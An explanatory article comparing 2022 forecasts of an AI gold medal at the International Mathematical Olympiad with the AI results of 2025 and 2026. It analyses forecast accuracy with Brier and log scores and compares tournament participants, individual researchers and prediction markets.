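# The 2022 XPT forecasts of an AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the 2025 results

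## What did the XPT ask about the Mathematical Olympiad, and what did participants answer?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chances of nuclear war, pandemics and AI catastrophe, along with many smaller, nearer-term events, including an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). That event, or something very close to it, happened in July 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025) reported, and five was enough for gold.

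The tournament's superforecasters, who had a proven record on short-run questions, gave that outcome a 2.3% probability. Its domain experts, who on this question were AI specialists, gave it 8.6%. The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), published both figures in September 2025 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…*, which summarised the results of the first questions to resolve.

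### The Olympiad, and what AI could do in 2022

The IMO is a yearly competition for school students. Countries send teams of up to six, but contestants work alone. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to work on three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. At most about one contestant in twelve gets a gold medal, so the cutoff depends on how hard the problems are and how strong the contestants are. In 2025 it was 35.

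The graders want proofs, so a correct final answer without an argument earns very little, and gaps in an argument lose points. The people who choose the problems reject any that look too much like known ones, so contestants cannot do well just by remembering old problems. These features made the contest appealing to AI researchers as a test of reasoning, but they also made an AI gold seem remote in 2022.

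In February 2022, OpenAI presented a program that wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The program solved some school competition problems, including two that OpenAI had adapted from past Olympiads, but it was still far from taking a full Olympiad exam.

Language models working in ordinary prose were improving faster. Their usual test was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions, on which the best models of early 2021 scored about 7%. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted progress on MATH and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For MMLU they put most of their probability on a score between 44% and 57% by June 2022. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasts for both tests were far too low. The miss was more striking on MATH, where the forecasters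 had expected about 13% and Google's Minerva model reached 50% at the end of June 2022.

In the XPT's first month, participants had a recent example of skilled forecasters underestimating AI's performance in mathematics. The example was easy to discount because MATH is graded only on the final answer, which a model can reach through faulty reasoning. Half marks on that test didn't imply much about a model's ability to write a complete proof of something new.

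A few people outside the tournament had already made forecasts about the Olympiad, and low probabilities were not unusual in 2022. In February of that year Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who had long argued about how suddenly AI would advance, agreed a bet on whether an AI would win gold by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded Yudkowsky's probability as 16% and gave his own as 4% for a related claim, that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem.

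### Who took part, and how the tournament ran

The XPT came out of the research group of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments had produced the first superforecasters. Here the term means forecasters who had done well in tournaments held by the Good Judgment Project, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within about two years. The July 2025 Olympiad was a technical matter and three years away when the XPT opened. Hadshar and FRI pointed out in their post *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there was little evidence that superforecasters keep their edge in technical fields such as AI or on long-range questions.

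The selection criteria for experts were looser. A 2022 call for applicants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited anyone who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The organisers offered a short training module in forecasting and between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in risks from AI. The organisers cautioned that their experts were not a representative sample of any field.

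The XPT had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar gives the two numbers the other way round, which looks like a slip, because 88 superforecasters answered the tournament's required question about human extinction from AI.

The participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, and later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate and new forecasts. Towards the end, the teams wrote up their reasoning in shared documents and read each other's. Each team had to produce a "rationale", a summary of the main arguments its members had made for higher and lower forecasts.

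The organisers paid participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive rationales. For questions due to resolve by 2030, they used an ordinary scoring rule, which pays forecasters according to what happens. That cannot work for an event in 2100, so on long-run questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which pays forecasters for predicting other participants' forecasts. The Olympiad question asked for a year, which could fall before or after 2030, so it did not clearly fall under either rule. FRI does not explain in its summary how it scored the question at the time.

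*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. Some of the reasons were practical. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, waiting more than a week for replies, and working in a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter noted that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out.

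The Olympiad question was also one of many competing for participants' attention, some of them about human extinction. The tournament had 59 main questions, many split by date or topic (FRI counts 172 in all), and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15.

XPT forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so participants could not revise their answers after seeing it. FRI scored their final forecasts in 2025.

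### The question and the form of the answers

The closest FRI's summary of the results comes to stating the Olympiad question is a chart caption, which describes the forecasts as predicting "the year in which AI will win a gold medal" at the contest. The summary does not include the question's exact wording or its resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether and when the event has happened.

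The missing criteria could affect the forecasts. The IMO awards medals only to its student contestants, so no AI can literally win gold. A workable rule has to name a substitute, such as a score at or above the year's gold threshold, and specify who grades the proofs, how long the machine may take, and whether people may translate the problems for it. Such rules varied in those years. The IMO Grand Challenge, which a group of researchers proposed in 2019, required proofs in a formal language and public release of the program before the contest. A forecaster with those conditions in mind would sensibly name a later year than one thinking only of the score. FRI treated "gold-level performance" in July 2025 as the event its participants had been forecasting.

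The caption shows that participants answered with years, so FRI almost certainly calculated the 2.3% and 8.6% figures from those answers afterwards.

FRI does not explain the conversion in its summary, but another XPT question shows how one can be done. The XPT asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a single system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine). Each forecaster gave three years, as a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The superforecasters' middle answers were 2035, 2060 and 2120. A forecaster who gave these years saw a 5% chance of advanced AI arriving by 2035, a 50% chance by 2060 and a 95% chance by 2120.

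A straight line between the known points gives an estimate for any year in between. From 2035 to 2060 the probability rises from 5% to 50%, or 1.8 points a year, so the estimate for 2045 is 5 + (10 × 1.8) = 23%. A smooth curve through the same two points would give a slightly different number.

The forecasters said only that 5% of their probability lay before 2035, so an analyst who wants a figure for 2030 has to assume a shape for the tail. If the Olympiad question used the same three percentiles, the superforecasters' 2.3% would also depend on an assumed tail, because it lies below the lowest point they supplied. The experts' 8.6% would lie between two points and depend less on the analyst's choice of curve. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the decimal in 2.3%. It is much safer to conclude that the superforecasters thought gold by 2025 very unlikely, and a good deal less likely than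 the experts did.

FRI's sentence about the July result is also ambiguous, because a forecast of a year can give either the probability of gold *by* 2025 or the probability of gold *in* 2025 and no earlier. The difference is probably small for the superforecasters, who gave gold by 2025 so little chance that they can hardly have given much to 2023 or 2024. For the experts, it could be a few percentage points.

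FRI does not state the median years in the text of its summary, but a secondary account implies about 2035 for the superforecasters and about 2030 for the domain experts. Those years are compatible with the percentages but do not follow from them, because forecasters with the same median year can assign different probabilities to an early date. If the years are right, the event came roughly ten years before the superforecasters' median and five years before the experts'.

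### How many people stand behind the numbers

In the XPT, a "domain expert" was a specialist in the subject of the question, so only AI specialists were domain experts on questions about AI. When FRI's analysts wanted a larger sample, they also reported a figure for "all experts", which included the biologists, the nuclear specialists and the people who study existential risk in general. The 8.6% figure comes from the domain experts alone.

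FRI does not say in its summary how many people in either group answered the Olympiad question. Hadshar gives counts for two other AI questions, and they are small.

| XPT question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which advanced AI arrives | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that human-level general AI exists | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

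The ranges arise because some people answered only part of a question. The tournament had just two domain experts for the question on the largest amount of computing power that anyone would use in an AI experiment.

If similar numbers from each group answered the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' median comes from about thirty people and the experts' from fewer than ten. With so few experts, adding or removing one or two could shift their median noticeably. The gap between the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% is still in the direction one would expect. The experts also expected advanced AI sooner, with a median year of 2046 compared with 2060 for the superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute staff found that the two groups were further apart on AI risk than on any other risk in the tournament.

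Discussion may have brought the superforecasters closer to agreement without making them more accurate. Over the four months, the standard deviation of their median estimates for the date of advanced AI fell by 38%, while that of the domain experts rose by 35%. Hadshar does not report the same calculation for the Olympiad.

Little has been published about why participants chose their years for the IMO question. FRI's summary quotes no rationale for it, and the team arguments that Hadshar collected come from questions about AI catastrophe, extinction, advanced AI and general AI. Some teams cited the speed of recent progress and the chance that larger models would keep improving. Others answered that the final steps might be the hardest, that training data might run out, and that earlier predictions about advanced AI had a poor record. Some participants may have reasoned the same way about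 the Olympiad, but a person can expect general AI to take forty years and still expect a machine to do well at contest mathematics in three.

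## What did the AI systems do in July 2025, and did it count as gold?

### The near miss of 2024

In 2024, a year before the two gold-level scores, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 on that year's problems, one point below the gold cutoff of 29. Of the 609 students who sat the exam, 58 reached the cutoff.

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean. It learned to do so by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts and the successful ones shape what it tries next. In the training described in Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated about a million problems from ordinary prose into Lean. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each one, Lean checked the result, and every correct proof went back into the training.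 For the hardest contest problems, the training continued during the contest. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system generated millions of variants of a problem and learned from them.

AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest of the contest, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2, which specializes in geometry, solved a fourth in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. A single mark of partial credit on either would have raised the total to gold, but a system built to find complete, checkable proofs is poorly suited to earning partial credit.

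The systems also had more help and time than students get. Experts translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days of computing, while students have nine hours for the whole exam. So after July 2024, a forecaster could see that the systems were close to a gold score, but had less reason to think they were close to achieving one under exam conditions. DeepMind did mention, near the end of its announcement, that it had also tried a system that worked in ordinary language, and that the results were promising.

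### Google's result

In 2025, Google DeepMind stopped using a formal language. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that a version of Gemini worked from the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in prose within the 4.5-hour limit. It earned full marks on Problems 1 to 5, for 35 points, but did not solve Problem 6.

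In Deep Think mode, the model uses what Google calls parallel thinking: it explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers, whereas an ordinary reasoning model follows a single line of thought. Google also gave this version extra reinforcement learning on theorem proving and other problems that take many steps. For the contest, the team gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips on Olympiad questions. Luong and Lockhart don't estimate how much the collection or the tips helped. Willison, a software developer who followed both announcements on his blog, noted that the model had no tools or internet access.

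IMO coordinators, who mark the students' papers, marked Google's answers by the same criteria. Evan Chen, who coordinated Problem 3, describes the process for students in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). The coordinators write a detailed marking scheme before they see any papers, then settle each score in a meeting with the leader of the student's team, who makes the best honest case for the work. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google's score and said the graders found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow.

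### OpenAI's result

An unnamed experimental model from OpenAI reached the same score on the same five problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei, who led the work. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in prose.

Wei attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to more "test-time compute", the computing a model does on each problem before it answers. His colleague Noam Brown said that OpenAI's first reasoning model thought for seconds and this one thought for hours. Brown also said that the team had to overcome the difficulty of grading proofs. Reinforcement learning is simple when the answer is a whole number, because a program can check it instantly, but an Olympiad proof runs to pages and may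 take an expert hours to grade. OpenAI said that it had new techniques for training on such tasks but gave no technical details.

OpenAI stressed that it had not built a specialist model. Its researcher Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025), which suggests it had received some. In the forum thread *openai claiming gold medal results*, started by Jiang (2025), another participant quoted Brown as saying that OpenAI had spent months collecting and training on high-quality mathematical data.

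Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then had to agree on the score. OpenAI chose these graders itself, which makes its score of 35 less secure than Google's. But it published the proofs, so anyone who doubted the score could check them for gaps. The proofs are hard to read, in a clipped style that Wei himself called distinct. The model offered no solution to Problem 6, and Wei said it had recognised that it did not have one.

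Neither model was available to the public, and the models that were available did much worse. The evaluation site MathArena had just tested several of them on the same six problems. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal, even though MathArena let the models make 32 attempts at each problem and pick the best. The products on sale in mid-July 2025 suggested that gold was some way off, and prediction markets also implied that it was unlikely that year.

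The exam favored the AI systems in one respect, because its first five problems were relatively approachable. Chen found them all "surprisingly accessible" and solved Problem 3 within an hour, though he normally considers himself lucky to solve a problem of that rank in four and a half hours. Problem 6 was far harder. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Forty-five students tied on exactly 35 points, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) emphasizes that this mix of problems made 35 a likely score for a strong solver.

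### The quarrel over the announcement

OpenAI announced its score on Saturday 19 July, while Google waited until Monday, when the IMO gave it permission. A volunteer grader complained in *IMO 2025* (2025) that the first company to announce had done so within an hour of the students receiving their medals. The grader also complained that staff from a rival firm then brought laptops to the celebration dinner and asked graders to mark their model's work on the spot. Brown replied that an IMO board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until the closing ceremony ended, and that it had done so.

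The same grader made a more substantial objection, calling any talk of "officially graded" AI solutions a misrepresentation "at best". The grader argued that consulting a few individual coordinators is very different from grading through channels that all the contest's officials have endorsed. This objection is hard to apply to the score itself, since Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed that Google had 35 points. It is stronger against calling the whole test "official". Scientific American reported that Dolinar also said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether any human was involved.

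### Which rules?

The strictest well-known rules for an AI gold come from the IMO Grand Challenge. To avoid disputes over marking, its organisers proposed that the AI receive each problem and return its proof in Lean. Each proof would have to be checkable by program within ten minutes, about as long as a human judge takes, and there would be no partial credit. The AI would have the same time limit as the students but could use unlimited computing power. It would also have to be open-source, easy to reproduce and public before the first day of the contest.

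These terms were ambitious. In 2020, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, told Quanta Magazine that if Lean entered that year's contest, "we'd probably get a zero". The organisers called the rules a preliminary proposal and never finalised them.

| | Grand Challenge proposal | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (gold threshold) | At or above the threshold | 28 (29) | 35 (35) | 35 (35) |
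| Language of the problems | Lean | Formal, after translation by hand | Ordinary prose | Ordinary prose |
| Time | 4.5 hours for three problems | Up to three days | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Public before the contest | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who checks the proofs | Lean | Two mathematicians | IMO coordinators | Three former medallists |

The 2025 systems met the Grand Challenge's requirements for score and time limit, but not those for formal proof and open release. People on the challenge's forum noticed this at once. On the day of Google's announcement, Thaman opened a thread there titled *gdm claims gold medal* (2025), in which one participant suggested relaxing the rules now that the IMO had approved a set of solutions. Thaman objected that nobody could waive the criteria after the event. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote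 that the intent of the challenge was "absolutely" to demand formal proof and open-source methods. Thaman also remarked that the organisers' assumption that a winning AI would need the problems in formal language had turned out to be weak.

Other forecasting questions had different rules, which can greatly affect how a question is resolved. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) asked for an open-source winner, so two secret models could not settle it. It was still unresolved in September 2025, when the estimated date was August 2026. Kalshi's betting market, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, a trading firm that sponsors a prize for AI mathematics, to decide the outcome.

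FRI applied the looser standard of "gold-level performance". Under the Grand Challenge rules, neither July result would have counted, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have drawn little criticism. But most people would take an AI gold medal to mean solving the problems as well as a gold medallist does. Formal proof was a way to make the marking indisputable, and much of the need for it goes away if the contest's own coordinators mark the work. Open release, by contrast, lets outsiders repeat the test, and nothing in the 2025 results made up for its absence.

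One good result was enough for the forecast. Even someone who distrusts OpenAI's choice of graders has Google's 35 to reckon with.

### Tao's warning

Even if everyone agreed on the marking, the results would still depend on the exam conditions. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who won IMO gold as a boy, made this point on Mastodon just after the contest. He asked readers to imagine a team of six students whose leader may change the format of the exam. The leader might give them days for each question, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or allow textbooks and computer algebra. The leader might also let all six work together, steer them away from dead ends, or submit only the best of their six answers. If they all failed, the leader could withdraw the team and never mention that it had taken part. The students would still have written every solution, but Tao argued that a team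 that might miss bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these formats.

Several items on Tao's list fit the AI systems closely. The 2024 entry had extra days and rewritten questions. In 2025 Google's model had general tips, and its parallel thinking resembles a team pooling its work. OpenAI has not said how many attempts its model made at each problem or how it picked the one to submit. Silent withdrawal, another item on the list, matters because a company that tests itself in private can publish only its successes. Tao concluded that comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, needed a controlled test not designed by the competitors. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been public beforehand.

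Defenders of the results accepted most of this but denied that it changed the main point. They argued that the differences matter a good deal for ranking OpenAI against Google, or either against a student, but much less for whether a machine can produce these proofs at all. Nearly any teenager given extra time, teammates and general tips would still score close to zero on an Olympiad paper. And a computer can run many copies of a model side by side whenever it is used, so letting it do so in an exam is not artificial.

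For the XPT question, the defenders have the stronger case, because participants were forecasting whether an AI would reach the standard, and the Grand Challenge set no limit on computing power. Undisclosed human steering would be different, because a mathematician who nudged the model towards the right idea would have supplied part of the ability being tested. There is no evidence that this happened at either company, but in 2025 the public had only the companies' own statements to rely on.

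### Perfect scores in 2026

The next Olympiad, in Shanghai in July 2026, partly settled this. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), announced that their systems had scored 42 out of 42. Agence France-Presse reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* that only seven of the 666 students did as well. The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the answers.

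Huawei entered an agent built for competitions, which could use outside tools for symbolic calculation and for drawing geometric figures, according to Zhong (2026) in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌*, a report on a Chinese technology site. The rules bar students from using such software. Xiaohongshu entered dots-note-3.0, a language model still in testing and the lightest of a family of three. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the company promised to make it open-source "in the near future". That was too late for the Grand Challenge's deadline, but a release would let outsiders rerun the test.

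Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He reported that each scored 42 points. The test was informal, and AFP did not say who marked the proofs, so these scores deserve less weight than those of the graded entries. Still, the best model MathArena could access a year earlier had scored 13.

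## How large was the miss, and did other forecasters do better?

The superforecasters missed by about ten years and the experts by about five. These misses were large relative to how far ahead they were forecasting. In October 2022, the superforecasters' median of 2035 implied a wait of about thirteen years, but the event happened in less than three.

Measuring the error in years uses only the median of a forecast. If two people both forecast 2035, the one who was nearly certain made a worse mistake than the one who thought 2025 quite possible. Scoring the probability each gave to what happened captures that difference, but the two usual ways of scoring it give different impressions of how large the miss was.

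Both groups did very badly by Brier score, and about equally so. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84.

The log score measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of calling a coin toss wrong. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. The superforecasters scored −log₂(0.023) = 5.4 bits, and the experts scored −log₂(0.086) = 3.5 bits. The 1.9-bit gap means the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

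The log score shows the difference between the groups better, because the Brier score barely differs between very low probabilities. A forecast of 1% would have scored 0.98 and a forecast of 0.1% would have scored 0.998, though the second probability is a tenth of the first. But the log score is also more sensitive to the exact figure, and the 2.3% is an estimate derived from forecasts of the year in which an AI would win gold. An estimate of 4% would have made the surprise 4.6 bits, and an estimate of 1% would have made it 6.6.

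### One miss among 38 questions

A single event can't show that a forecast was bad. Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 tries. The result does give meaningful but inconclusive evidence about which group to prefer. Someone who started with even odds between the two forecasts should now put about 79% on the experts' (3.7 ÷ 4.7).

There is also a selection problem, because the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 questions and people talk about the Olympiad because it was the worst of the AI misses. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance to some region of outcomes, such as "far sooner than I expect", on each of 38 independent questions, the chance that at least one outcome falls in its region is 1 − 0.977³⁸, or 59%. So a miss of this size somewhere in the tournament was more likely than not.

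That calculation favors the superforecasters because it treats related questions as independent. With ten independent questions instead of 38, the chance falls to 21%. With four, the number of AI benchmark results that FRI singled out, it falls to 9%.

### The other three AI benchmarks

Besides the Olympiad, these were MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test with questions about long passages. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result.

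| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

FRI's summary does not define "the probability of the achieved outcome". MATH, MMLU and QuALITY have numerical answers, and the probability of any one exact score is close to zero, so the phrase must refer to a range. The most natural range is every score at least as high as the one AI reached. That would match the Olympiad figure, which is the probability that AI would win gold no later than it did.

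On that reading, 50% would mean that the result matched the forecaster's median. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was therefore hardly an error. Their 25% on MMLU was an ordinary one, since a calibrated forecaster should see results at least that far above the median one time in four. The superforecasters' 7.2% and 9.3% are harder to excuse.

All eight figures are below 50%, so both groups expected slower progress than occurred on every question. The shared direction of the errors matters more than the size of any one of them, because such errors add up instead of cancelling out for anyone who relies on many forecasts together. It also suggests a common cause, which may affect the AI questions that have yet to resolve. General caution about new technology can't fully explain the errors, because the same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture.

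Still, the four results in the table are related. Better language models raised the scores on all three tests and then reached gold at the Olympiad, so a forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all four. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probability for all four results would have been 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about one in 32,000. If the Olympiad gold could only have come along with the other three results, the probability would have been 2.3%, or one in 43. The right figure is somewhere between these, and it seems safer to count the results as one or two surprises than as four.

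A single paper upset the forecasts in Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest. Ajeya Cotra recalls in *Language models surprised us* (2023) that the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% by June 2022 extremely unlikely. The Minerva paper proved them wrong on 29 June, one day before the deadline. Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters did.

Some XPT participants cited that result as a warning, but the superforecasters as a group were slow to adjust to it. In their first round they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would pass 55% by 2024, although Minerva had already scored 50%. They later raised their forecasts, but not by enough.

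Forecasts of AI do not always err this way. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found no evidence that forecasts in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI leaned overall towards slow or fast progress. Some people making forecasts alongside the XPT also did better on the same tests, at least for a year ahead. In mid-2022 Steinhardt predicted the MATH and MMLU records for the following summer, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, close to the middle. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, he and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated in that experiment, and superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were furthest off.

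### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The closest forecasts to compare, for the Olympiad itself, come from a February 2022 disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in one of the years 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for the Grand Challenge. When he noticed that its rules required an open-source program, he restated his forecast as more than 16% that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano later treated this as exactly 16%.

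Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold, meaning that observers might give Yudkowsky's judgement more weight. The amount comes from the log score, since Yudkowsky gave gold twice the probability that Christiano did, and a factor of two is one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%.

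| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Made in | Probability | Brier score | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 0.71 | 2.6 |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 |
| XPT domain experts | October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 |

Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano, but he also thought an AI gold by 2025 was unlikely. Christiano's forecast was almost the same as that of the XPT's AI specialists, who had eight more months of evidence, including Minerva. The superforecasters also had those extra months, but the probability they gave was less than a third of Christiano's.

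One commenter under Christiano's post gave a higher probability, 30%, but said it was only an intuition. Another thought that most people working in deep learning would say more than 16%. These comments are weak evidence, because people who expected an early success had more reason to comment, and nobody counted those who stayed quiet.

Christiano said in advance how a gold would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also take it as a sign that his error bars were too narrow. He expected to learn little about extrapolating trends, since Olympiad results showed almost no trend.

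Christiano added that he would update in the same direction, but by less, if an AI won gold in some years without being able to solve the hardest problems. His 4% forecast for the hardest problem referred to Problem 6, unless the mix of subjects pointed to Problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, when Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof solved Problem 6 that year but not Problem 3. In 2025, neither company's model solved Problem 6. The hardest-problem forecast, the more confident of Christiano's two, therefore came out right.

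Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would settle the question in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept proofs in prose or in a formal language, and a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He ruled out partial credit, runs of more than four and a half hours for a day's problems, and systems that their makers had adjusted after seeing the exam. He also ruled out making a hundred full attempts and reporting only the lucky one. After the July announcements, he confirmed that the market should resolve to yes.

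In the same comment he tried to explain his low number. In 2021 he first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, and he raised his estimate only after looking at actual problems and medal cutoffs. He called this a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own domain (he had been at the Olympiad in 2008). He said he then kept his final figure lower because he wanted to stay consistent. But he attributed most of the error to AI's public progress in mathematics, which had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

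He had also pictured a different kind of winner, a traditional theorem prover that would solve the more mechanical problems in a year with a low cutoff. That was a fair description of the 2024 silver. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model would solve hard combinatorics problems, but winning gold in 2025 did not require solving them.

### Wei and Metaculus

In 2021, Alexander Wei, who went on to lead OpenAI's 2025 effort, was Steinhardt's doctoral student and predicted that AI would reach 30% on MATH by July 2025. He thought everyone else was too optimistic, according to the announcement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Steinhardt's forecasters had predicted 52% for 2025. Minerva passed Wei's figure three years early and almost reached theirs. Wei's forecast was about a different test and came a year before the XPT, so it can't rank him against the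 participants. It does show that technical knowledge didn't prevent people from underestimating AI's progress, even someone who would later build the winning system.

Metaculus forecasters were also predicting an Olympiad gold when the XPT ran in autumn 2022, on a question opened in March 2021. However, the question's open-source condition limits its use as a comparison, because a forecaster could be sure that a model that was not open-source would succeed by 2025 and still name a later year.

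Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), which also lists the site's related forecasts, gives some idea of how much such conditions matter. On 4 July 2025, eleven days before the contest, the estimate was January 2026 for gold by a publicly available language model and June 2026 for gold by an open-source AI.

### What was still surprising in July 2025

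Betting markets show how opinion moved between the XPT and the 2025 results. The market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement ran on Manifold, where people bet with play money. Its price started surprisingly high. In early 2022 one trader reported pushing it down from 58% to 40% alone, and complained that the bet would tie up the stake for years. A price that one person can move by 18 points is not much of a crowd forecast, so Manifold does not deserve credit for beating the superforecasters in 2022.

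The 2024 silver changed the odds more than any other news. The market page shows a 20-point jump beside an early report (later retracted) of the result, and a 30-point jump beside Google DeepMind's announcement. The price was 69% soon afterwards, then drifted down to 45% on 12 July 2025, three days before the contest.

Part of the reason appears in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, a second market that covered only the 2025 contest. In March 2025, the leading language models scored under 5% on the US national olympiad, which, like the IMO, requires full proofs. A few weeks later, a newer Gemini model scored about 25%, and traders disagreed about what the difference meant.

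Real-money markets implied a much lower chance of an AI gold than Manifold did, at 30% against about 70%. In April 2025, Kalshi's contract cost about 30 cents and paid a dollar if an AI won gold. One trader suggested that the real-money markets might require the winning AI to be open-source. That could explain much of the gap, since the Grand Challenge committee had a part in settling Kalshi's market.

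Scored in the same way as the earlier forecasts, the 45% forecast amounts to 1.2 bits of surprise, compared with 5.4 for the superforecasters' 2.3%. The two forecasts come from different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about four of the superforecasters' 5.4 bits came from progress that was already visible by the summer of 2025, before the contest. Forecasts in this field are much more accurate over shorter horizons. In a survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

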